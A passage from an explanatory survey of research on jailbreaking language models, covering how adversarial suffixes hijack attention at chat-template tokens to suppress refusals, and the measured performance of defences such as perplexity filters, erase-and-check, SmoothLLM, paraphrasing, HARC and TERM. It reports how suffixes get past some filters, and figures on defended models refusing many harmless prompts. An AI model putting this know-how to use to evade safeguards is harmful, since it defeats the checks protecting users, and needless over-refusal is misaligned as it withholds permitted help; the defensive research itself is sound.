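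A chat service inserts a few tokens between the user's text and the answer to mark where one turn ends and the next begins. These template tokens are the last ones the model processes before it starts writing. Information can pass from one token's vector to another's only through attention, so the researchers could block it between particular tokens by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer.

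In tests on 1,000 successful attacks, blocking the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens consistently made the model refuse. Blocking the flow from the suffix to the opening words of the answer did so only occasionally. The suffix therefore suppresses refusals mainly through its effect on the template tokens, before the model starts its answer.

The suffix evidently used that route for more than producing an agreeable opening. Cutting the route restored refusals, but this could have been simply because it removed the opening. To check, the researchers supplied the opening themselves and cut the route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the previously successful cases still failed.

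The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made the same harmful request, but one had succeeded and the other had failed. The researchers copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful case into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt's text. In most pairs, the failed prompt then got a harmful answer. Also copying the output at the first few answer tokens raised the success rate slightly, and including later tokens raised it almost no further.

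These two experiments are stronger evidence than the shift in attention alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the outcome changed accordingly. The cut was more precise than the copy, since it removed only what came from the suffix. The copied output also included whatever the template tokens had taken from the request and the rest of the prompt.

Kwon ran into a related difficulty when trying to restore refusals after a supplied opening. Copying in the model's average internal state for harmful requests brought back refusals every time, but so did copying in the average state for harmless requests, which means the copying had merely disrupted the answer. That problem is less serious for Ben-Tov and colleagues, since random disruption is unlikely to produce a useful answer to a particular harmful request. However, a copy that weakened refusals in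 some general way could also have produced their result.

### Measuring the suffix's dominance

Since a token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the output. Let $y$ be the attention output at the last template token in one layer, and let $y_i$ be the part that comes from token $i$, which is its value multiplied by its weight and added up over the heads. The dominance score of a stretch of text $T$ is

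$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right)\cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

The score measures how far the contribution of $T$ points in the direction of the total. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, -1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 4/16, or 0.25. The scores of all the tokens add up to one, but a part that points against the total has a negative score, so another part can score above one.

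The researchers plotted one example in which a successful suffix followed a harmful request. The request's influence on the last template token began to fade after about the seventh layer, and beyond the fifteenth, the suffix accounted for most of the output. The researchers call this hijacking. They then used 30 harmful requests to compare adversarial suffixes with random characters and words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, harmless instructions about how to begin, and handwritten jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, adversarial suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind of added text.

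Handwritten jailbreaks also got harmful answers, but with much less dominance, so a model can fail to refuse without this extreme form of hijacking. The finding concerns one family of automatically produced suffixes and may not explain jailbreaks that present a request as fiction or professional research.

The researchers next asked why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. Most of the Gemma suffixes worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. In a sample of 350 suffixes, those with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

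A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, with dominance accounting for roughly 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks. Layer 20 was also among the layers with the strongest correlation, while the first and last layers showed none. Another 20 requests gave similar values, so the choice of layer did not depend on one set of requests, but these tests used the same suffixes.

The researchers calculated dominance before the model wrote anything, so it is not just a side effect of answering. The relationship also held when they looked only at refusals. The most widely effective suffixes all had very high dominance, which suggests that hijacking is closer to a requirement for wide effectiveness than a guarantee of it.

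### Weakening the largest contributions

If a suffix works by taking over the template tokens, a developer might stop it by limiting how much any part of the user's text can contribute to them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this without retraining the models. Their method ranks all contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, across all heads and layers, by attention weight and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. It does this for every prompt, harmful or not, so it doesn't need to detect a suffix.

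They tested the method on 1,500 prompts with suffixes. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to everyday instructions, and with the MMLU exam.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in AlpacaEval score | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | -2.2 points | -1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | -1.0 point | -0.7 points |
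| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | -1.6 points | -0.6 points |

The researchers deliberately chose a difficult set of prompts, so the starting rate of 60% does not show how often suffixes usually work. Most suffixes for Gemma worked on far fewer requests. The drop is still large in all three models, and it supports the proposed mechanism because the method affects only a small part of the computation.

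The method had little effect on usefulness by these measures, but it did change the answers to everyday instructions. The new answers scored between 0.55 and 0.70 against the old ones on a scale of overlapping wording, where 1 means identical text. The researchers consider this a minimal change. It would matter little in casual conversation, but a developer whose product depends on exact output would want to test the method on that output first.

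The suffixes in this experiment were made against unprotected models, so the results show how well the method stops existing suffixes. A harder, adaptive test would use suffixes made against the protected model, which might get past the method. Suffixes still succeeded nearly a quarter of the time in Llama, which suggests that some depend less on a few large contributions. Only someone who runs the model can use the method, because it changes calculations inside the model. A business that rents access to a commercial chatbot would have to rely on the chatbot's developer to add it.

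### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they mention an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. Both results can be correct if a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B represent harm and refusal separately. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that influenced refusals in seven categories of harmful request. They took the features that mattered in every category to represent refusal, and those that mattered only in particular categories,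 such as violence or drugs, to represent harm.

Reversing and amplifying the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Recognising harm therefore seems to contribute to refusing. Suffixes made of readable words, which made the request seem more innocent, also reduced the activity of the refusal features, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

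Models seem to vary in whether they still detect the harm in a successful attack. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly harmful requests with reworded versions that got harmful answers. In Llama, the rewording reduced the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the rewording may have partly impaired its detection of harm as well.

Kwon found that small models gave strong internal signs of recognising harm in the same requests that they went on to answer when supplied with the opening of an answer. The opening did not change these signs because it comes after the request, so it cannot alter what the model has already computed about the request. For the same reason, a supplied opening cannot affect a monitor that reads this internal signal. A suffix could affect the monitor, because it comes before the point where the monitor takes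 its reading.

With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The internal signal of harm was somewhat stronger for the requests it refused. The best measurement of that signal separated refused from answered requests with an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 would be chance. So the signal contributes to refusal, but something else can outweigh it. With only 70 requests, other differences between them might explain part of the result.

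### More than one direction

Later studies suggest that a single refusal direction is too simple a description for some models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarises 2025 work that found families of directions that can control refusals. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that one direction could account for refusals in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

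Model size alone can't explain this, because Arditi and colleagues found a single effective direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their models dated from 2024 or earlier, whereas Qwen3 came out in 2025 and can reason at length before it answers. The two studies also found their directions by different methods. Newer training may have spread refusal over more directions, or the newer method may pick out a less effective first direction.

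Kwon asked the narrower question of whether one direction separates the harmful requests that a model refuses from those it answers. In the Qwen family, no single direction did this well (the best had an AUC of 0.73), and none could be used to control the decision. A measure that combined all the entries of the vector reached about 0.85. In SmolLM2, another small open model, one direction was enough. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, because a direction can be necessary for refusal without being a good predictor of which harmful requests the model will answer.

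If refusal involves several directions, a suffix that suppresses one of them may leave others intact. The match with the refusal direction is then only a partial measure of how close a model is to refusing. This problem affects the experiments that cut the route from the suffix less, because they measured success by the model's answers, which does not require knowing how many directions there are.

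### Mixed results on other models

Yeo and colleagues also planned to study meaningless suffixes, but found the standard method for producing them "ineffective for both models" and used readable ones instead. They do not explain why the method failed. Their two models match two of the three that Ben-Tov and colleagues used in family and size, so the different outcomes make it hard to say how vulnerable these models are.

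The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Most of the suffixes made for Gemma worked on only a small share of requests, and it took a collection of 1,200 to find the strongest. A team that tried a few suffixes on a few requests each could easily have seen only refusals. The studies also used different classifiers to identify harmful answers, which can greatly change the success rate. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but neither would contradict the mechanism, which concerns how a suffix works when it does work.

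Evidence from newer models is also mixed. The test of 32 open models used readable added text, so the rise of 2.8 to 5.0 points is not evidence about meaningless suffixes. But Li and colleagues also tried 56 existing jailbreak methods on eight of the models, and suffixes of the 2023 kind were among the most effective. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that refusal was spread across a model's layers and that larger models resisted suffixes at the computing budget available. An attacker with a larger budget might still succeed.

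The detailed account of hijacking is therefore based on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly on one with 2 billion. Commercial chatbots are far larger, have had more safety training and often use filters. Their developers could run the same experiments, because the cut requires only access to the model's attention weights. Outsiders lack that access, so they can observe whether a suffix works but not why.

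### Suffixes and repeated words

Repetition and adversarial suffixes both change how a model distributes attention, which can reduce the influence of the original request or instruction. A long run of one word draws attention through many copies that each take a small share, while a suffix does so through a few tokens with very high scores. In the softmax example above, about seven extra tokens with a score of 2 would take as much weight from the request as the single token with a score of 4.

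A hijacking suffix receives high attention weight and contributes a lot to the output, unlike an attention sink, which contributes little. The dominance score therefore detects the suffix, which attention weights alone might not reveal.

The experiments also changed different parts of the model. Yona and colleagues switched off neurons in an early layer, while Ben-Tov and colleagues cut attention between the suffix and the template tokens. Neither group showed that repeated words suppress the refusal direction or that a suffix creates a false sink.

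The outputs also differ, since a model misled by a suffix stays coherent and answers the question, unlike a model that diverges. The suffix interferes at the point where the model would normally begin a refusal. Although the request has lost most of its influence on the last template token, the model can still answer it, presumably because each token of the answer can attend to the request directly.

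A fix for one problem therefore probably won't fix the other. Holding a neuron steady to prevent false sinks would still let a suffix dominate the template tokens. Shrinking the largest 1% of contributions would do little about a long run of equal ones. In the earlier example with 495 copies and five instruction tokens, all with the same score, the top 1% is only five tokens, which together hold 1% of the weight.

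## Defences that block or clean unusual input

A business that rents access to a chatbot cannot change the model's internal calculations, but it can check text before the model receives it and reject or clean up any that looks unusual. Researchers ran most of the early tests of this idea in 2023, on models that developers have since replaced. The success rates from those tests are out of date, but later tests have found many of the same weaknesses.

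### Rules against repetition and limits on length

The simplest rule divides the number of different tokens in a text by the total number of tokens, and rejects the text if the result is too low. A sequence of five different tokens that appears 20 times scores 5/100, or 0.05. This measure catches repeated sequences as well as repeats of a single token, which were all that OpenAI's first block covered. Ordinary text also scores lower as it gets longer, because common words recur, so a developer would have to score stretches of a fixed length.

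A program that only counts repeats will also flag harmless text, such as the chorus of a song, a table with the same entry in most cells, or a server log. It will also flag rows of the same letter, which a person with a tremor may type by holding keys down too long.

A length limit stops long runs whatever they contain, and keeps an instruction from competing with a huge amount of other text. But a low limit would also block people who have good reasons to paste in contracts, research papers or computer code. The limit should depend on the longest text the filter can classify reliably, which may be much shorter than the longest it can process. It also has to apply to the whole service, because the end of a text goes unchecked if the filter receives only the first part and the downstream model receives all of it.

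### Cleaning characters and spacing

Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. A program might replace look-alike characters from other alphabets, delete invisible characters and reduce several spaces to one, so that the filter receives more familiar tokens. Meta's modified tokenizer for Prompt Guard 2 has a similar purpose.

Some changes are safer to undo than others. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM catalogue of 68 small changes to text and uses a language model to judge whether they preserve meaning. Changes to layout, and to conventions such as date formats, preserved meaning in every pair tested, while changes to words, including typing errors and synonyms, preserved it in 74%. The test was small, but it suggests that a program can standardise the layout of plain prose with little risk but will sometimes make mistakes when correcting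 words.

Code, mathematics and non-English text are harder to clean because cleaning can change their meaning. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to structure a program, so removing them can break the code. NFKC, a common method of standardizing Unicode text, turns 10² into 102. Persian uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, so a filter that strips invisible characters would misspell some words. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one would garble Russian.

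A developer can avoid this damage by giving the cleaned copy to the filter and the original to the downstream model. However, the filter may then miss something that the cleaning removed but the model still receives. The filter could check both copies, but this would give it a second chance to raise a false alarm.

### Perplexity

Neither counting repeats nor cleaning characters does much about a meaningless suffix made of ordinary characters. For that, researchers turned to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

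$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The quantity in the brackets is the average surprise from the experiments on re-split text. If every token has the same probability, the perplexity is one divided by that probability:

| Probability of each token | Perplexity | Typical text |
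|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Random-looking characters |
| 0.05 | 20 | Ordinary prose |
| 0.9 | about 1.1 | One word repeated many times |

(When the probabilities differ, the relevant average is the geometric mean, so a few very unlikely tokens can raise the perplexity a lot.)

A filter that blocks all text with a perplexity above 500 would stop the random-looking text but pass the repeated word, because repetition is even more predictable than ordinary prose. A developer could add a lower limit to catch repetition, but it would also catch text that the model has memorised, such as a software licence or a famous poem.

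Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found both very high and very low perplexity in one dataset. They used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 requests with machine-made suffixes, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A separate group scored below 18 because their suffixes were still the placeholder that the suffix-generating program starts from, a repeated punctuation mark. The placeholder had no known effect on refusals, so missing it did no harm, but its low score shows how easily repeated text can pass a filter that blocks only high perplexity.

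### Early tests of perplexity filters

Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a strange passage inside ordinary text. If four fifths of a prompt has a perplexity of 20 and the rest has a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole is $e^{0.8\ln 20 + 0.2\ln 10000}$, or about 69, which looks harmless. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the prompt if the perplexity of any stretch is too high.

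In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on suffixes made to attack two open models. They calculated perplexity with each of five models in turn, and set each limit at the highest score among a set of plainly worded harmful requests so that the filters would react only to the suffix. Almost no suffixes got past the filters.

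The filters also flagged harmless everyday instructions, on average 6.3% of them for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. By comparison, Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Jain and colleagues considered their filters too heavy-handed to use alone and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them.

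The researchers also ran an adaptive test, using new suffixes made to look less strange. Most got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Making the suffixes look more ordinary also made them less effective at preventing refusals. The result was encouraging, but they warned that better methods of producing suffixes might appear.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by training a small classifier on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helps because many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short, while requests with a suffix are fairly long. The classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix prompts in the test set, and the published scores imply at most two or three false alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts. The training and test prompts came from the same collections, so the false-alarm rate could be higher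 on unfamiliar traffic. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, because they read like normal text.

### Harmless text that looks strange

In Alon and Kamfonas's data, the harmless text with high perplexity included code, mathematics, misspelled English and words from other languages. Some of it scored ten times as high as the adversarial suffixes. A single typo can be enough to give a short text high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137, which rises to 1,045 when a "d" is added at the end.

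People with dyslexia or limited control of their hands may make errors in most of what they type. A service could therefore have a low average false-alarm rate and still work badly for them every day. None of the tests described here reports a separate rate for these users, or for song lyrics or tables, so the size of the problem can't be determined from the averages. A developer could measure it with a few hundred real examples from each group.

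A measure that takes less computation has a similar weakness with languages. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token, which requires a tokenizer but no model. Encoded text breaks into many short tokens. In the paper's example, a 613-character English passage takes up 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token), but 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token) after a simple letter-substitution cipher. A limit between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, separated plain from encoded prompts with over 99% accuracy.

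The false-alarm rate could be higher than that accuracy suggests, because the dataset had about five encoded prompts for every plain one. With the GPT-4o tokenizer, 0.2% of verdicts were wrong, or about 240 prompts. If those were all plain prompts, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.2%. The plain prompts were all in English. The method worked much worse on Chinese and Arabic, and Zychlinski and Kainan had to add a second tokenizer to recognise text in other scripts. The method would also miss word repetition, because a repeated common word has a normal number of characters per token.

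Ordinary safety filters raise a different kind of false alarm. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that they often react to words such as "bomb" in historical or medical discussions. If such a discussion also contains many typing errors, it could trigger both kinds of false alarm.

### Judging long inputs in pieces

A developer can also split a long text into pieces and run the filter on each one separately, as Meta advises for Prompt Guard 2. Each piece is then about as long as the filter's training examples, and harmless material in other pieces cannot dilute a harmful passage. Splitting also saves computing power in a filter where every token attends to every other, since dividing a text into 20 equal pieces cuts the total number of comparisons between tokens to a twentieth.

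The main cost is an increase in false alarms, because a single flagged piece blocks the document. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of blocking a harmless document of $n$ pieces is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of pieces, a harmless document of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of being blocked, and one of 100 pieces has a 63% chance. To keep the chance at 1% for a 20-piece document, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of pieces.

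In practice, false alarms are not independent. The pieces of a biology textbook resemble one another, so a filter that wrongly flags one will probably flag several. The overall rate of false alarms is therefore lower than the formula gives, but they are concentrated among people who work in certain fields.

Cutting the input into pieces can also make a filter miss a harmful request, because the request may be split between two pieces or every piece may be harmless by itself. Overlapping the pieces helps with the first problem, but it adds checks and therefore false alarms. The second problem requires a check of the whole text.

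### Removing parts of the input

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it. The method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags the original or any shortened version.

If the filter catches a harmful request on its own, the procedure is guaranteed to catch it with any added suffix up to the maximum length, even a new one, because one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed detection rate was 92% on a standard set of harmful requests. The procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts when it removed up to 20 tokens. A small DistilBERT-based filter did better on both measures after training on similar prompts and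 on shortened harmless ones.

The guarantee takes much more computation if the added text can be anywhere in the prompt. A 20-token prompt has 20 versions with one token missing, but 60,459 with one to six missing. Even with the small filter, checking every version with up to six tokens removed took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm, and Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when the procedure removed tokens from the middle as well as the end. For suffixes, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught over 90% of attacks in a fraction of a second, but without the guarantee.

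The guarantee covers only text added to a request, so it does not apply when someone rewords or misspells the request itself. It also cannot make the filter better at recognising plain requests.

### Altering the input and taking a vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing about a tenth of the characters in a machine-made suffix usually stopped it from working, although people and models can still read an ordinary sentence with that many errors. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and gives all the copies to the model. A judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns one from the majority.

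If each altered copy has an 80% chance of stopping the attack, the chance that at least three of five copies stop it is 94%. But if each copy has only a 40% chance, voting lowers the chance to 32%. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only when altering the prompt usually stops the attack.

Without SmoothLLM, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2, both open chat models. When SmoothLLM used more than six altered copies of the prompt, they succeeded less than 1% of the time on either model. Suffixes designed to get past SmoothLLM did no better, although the researchers made them using an approximation of the defence. SmoothLLM was less effective against readable jailbreaks written by another language model, roughly halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

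SmoothLLM's formal guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack nearly always fails, which is more realistic but gives a less certain result.

Ten copies require ten answers from the model, and the changed characters also make harmless questions harder to answer. Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% of characters changed. Robey and colleagues largely avoided this loss by using the altered copies only for the vote, then answering the original prompt if the vote indicated no harm.

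A language model can also rewrite the prompt before it is answered. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes replacing random errors with several rewrites that preserve the meaning. Jain and colleagues tried a single paraphrase, which reduced the suffixes' success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. It also reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%. Paraphrasing removes the suffix, but it doesn't make a model refuse harmful requests that it would answer without one. Another model answered 95% of the harmful requests without a suffix and still answered 88% of the paraphrased ones.

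The same researchers also tried splitting prompts into unusual tokens. This cut the suffixes' success rate on Vicuna only to 52%, and raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests in their normal tokens, and refused less reliably when the tokens changed.

### Tests on newer models

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested these defences on six open models with 100 publicly shared jailbreaks, all in readable language. The perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials. Removing more tokens in erase-and-check did not change the attack success rate, because there was no suffix to remove. The random character changes in SmoothLLM raised the success rate.

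*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 defences. The tests on Llama 3.1 8B combined 50 harmful requests with nine kinds of attack. The machine-made suffixes never worked on the undefended model, so the early defences could not lower their success rate. With SmoothLLM, the suffixes worked on one request in 50. Averaged over all nine attacks, the success rate was 34% with no defence, 21% with erase-and-check, 20% with SmoothLLM and under 1% with paraphrasing.

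They measured false alarms on 250 harmless prompts, many of which contain alarming words, and also gave the models 200 plainly harmful ones:

| Model and defence | Harmless prompts refused | Plain harmful prompts answered | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 8.0% | 2.5% | 14 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, erase-and-check | 46.8% | 0% | 19 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 8.0% | 59 s |
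| Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrasing | 33.2% | 6.5% | 41 s |
| Qwen3.5 4B, none | 2.4% | 3.7% | 72 s |
| Qwen3.5 4B, erase-and-check | 2.8% | 2.6% | 86 s |
| Qwen3.5 4B, SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 11.5% | 825 s |
| Qwen3.5 4B, paraphrasing | 18.8% | 10.4% | 131 s |

Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the attacks on Llama but made the model refuse a third of the harmless prompts. Erase-and-check refused almost half of the harmless prompts with Llama but hardly any extra with Qwen, which suggests that its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the models involved. Mia and colleagues also tried Prompt Guard, which in their setup stopped every attack and refused every harmless prompt. Its perfect attack score is therefore not evidence that it can tell the two apart.

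Both methods that alter the text made the models answer more of the plainly harmful requests. This matches the earlier result with unusual tokens and the rise that Pratap and colleagues found with character changes. Some of the increase could be a grading error, since Robey and colleagues noticed that judges sometimes counted a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a successful attack. But the increase also appeared with paraphrasing, which produces readable prompts. A rewrite may make a harmful request sound milder, so a developer who uses one should also run the safety filter on the original text.

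## Defences that retrain the model or check its answer

Rules against unusual input do little to stop a harmful request that looks like ordinary text. A developer who controls the model can also train it to refuse more reliably, adjust its calculations while it runs, or check its answer before the user sees it.

### Refusals beyond the first words

The finding that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with the base models, which had no safety training. At each token of a harmful answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

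$$D = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model, respectively, give to $x$ as the next token. If training cuts a model's chance of starting with agreement from 90% to 1%, and the model otherwise refuses, $D$ is about 2.2. If training only lowers the probability of a harmful continuation later in the answer from 90% to 85%, $D$ is about 0.01. In both families, $D$ dropped in this way after the first few tokens.

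A model that has learned only to start with a refusal can look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. Starting its answers with the opening words of a refusal cut the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for why training stops there. People who write example answers have no natural reason to write one that starts harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

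To address this, they trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They report that this changed the model's predictions later in the answer. The training often made the model more resistant to adversarial suffixes, repeated attempts and answer openings supplied by an attacker.

A later method also suppresses unsafe tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on pairs of better and worse answers with a staged version. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. They think this explains why the staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer. The 200 answers resembled the training data,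 though, so the effect may be weaker on unfamiliar material.

### Linking the recognition of harm to refusal

A model can show internal signs of recognising a harmful request and still answer it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by measuring separate internal directions for harm and refusal. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, while requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. The harm signal returned once the model was writing a harmful answer, strongly for the persona jailbreaks and more weakly for the code, but too late to change the course of the answer.

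HARC is a training method that tries to make the two signals appear together. For a harmful request, it adds this penalty:

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Each $p$ measures, from -1 to 1, how closely the model's internal vector lines up with that direction, and $m$ is the target. If $m$ is 0.5 and a disguised request gives a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, HARC penalises any positive signal. It applies the same penalties to the start of the answer, to catch harm that the model detects only while writing. The two directions moved closer together during training, although nothing in the formula makes one signal trigger the other.

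Chua and colleagues tested HARC against four kinds of jailbreak and compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. They measured false refusals on harmless prompts that sound alarming, and general ability on five standard tests:

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | General ability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
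| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

HARC did better than the ordinary training on every measure, but it also includes a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. The ordinary training had no such term, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the low refusal rate comes from linking the two signals.

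HARC is less effective against requests disguised as code than its averages suggest. These requests still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama, down from 35.0%, and 34.0% of the time on Qwen, down from 41.7%. HARC strengthens the model's existing harm signal, and these requests produce very little of it. None of the four jailbreaks used a meaningless suffix, so HARC's effect on such suffixes is unknown. Someone who can retrain the model can remove the protection with a few harmful examples, so HARC is more useful for a hosted service than for a model that anyone can download.

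### Training on varied tokens

In one of the 2023 tests of input cleaning, splitting plain harmful requests into unusual tokens made a model answer more of them. If models learn to refuse requests only in their usual tokens, varying the tokens during training might help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, using questions about the letters in words. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on normal tokens answered 94.0% of the questions correctly when they were split normally, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when they were split randomly.

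Training on randomly split text almost eliminated this loss. After the most varied training, the model was 6 points more accurate on random splits than on normal tokens, perhaps because smaller pieces reveal more of the letters that the questions are about.

How the splits were chosen mattered. An existing method divides a token in two, then may divide one of the pieces again. It can never split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues instead sampled evenly from all possible splits with a given number of pieces. When they tested the models on splits chosen to cause wrong answers, the normally trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained on evenly sampled splits got 69.6% right.

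This training doesn't slow the model down in use. Putting ten unusually split examples in the prompt, without retraining, helped much less. The study covered only question answering, so it is not known whether the training preserves refusals. A developer could test this by training the model to refuse harmful requests that are split in many ways, then measuring how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests.

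### Adjusting the model while it answers

The neuron repair for repeated words and the weakening of a suffix's largest contributions both change a model's calculations without retraining it. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against many kinds of jailbreak. It relies on normalised entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread and was also used in the study of repeated prompts and filters.

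TERM records the entropy in one layer near the end of the prompt, then keeps measuring it as the model writes. If attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt, a running score $C$ rises from 0 towards 1. TERM then multiplies whatever the layer adds to the most recent tokens' vectors by

$$\omega = \max(-1,\; 1-\beta C)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta$ at 2, a score of 0.25 halves the layer's contribution. A score of 0.75 gives -0.5, so the layer subtracts half of what it would normally have added.

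The average success rate across seven kinds of attack fell from 62% to 3% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 59% to 2% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 70% to 11% on Gemma 2 9B. The success rate of machine-made suffixes fell from 40% to zero on Llama but only from 10% to 8% on Gemma. All three models also refused fewer harmless prompts, and Llama ran at 94% of its original speed.

TERM's results varied more on other models. It cut the average attack success rate on Qwen3 8B only from 33% to 32%. On Gemma 3 4B, the rate fell from 57% to 37%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.7% to 11.7%.

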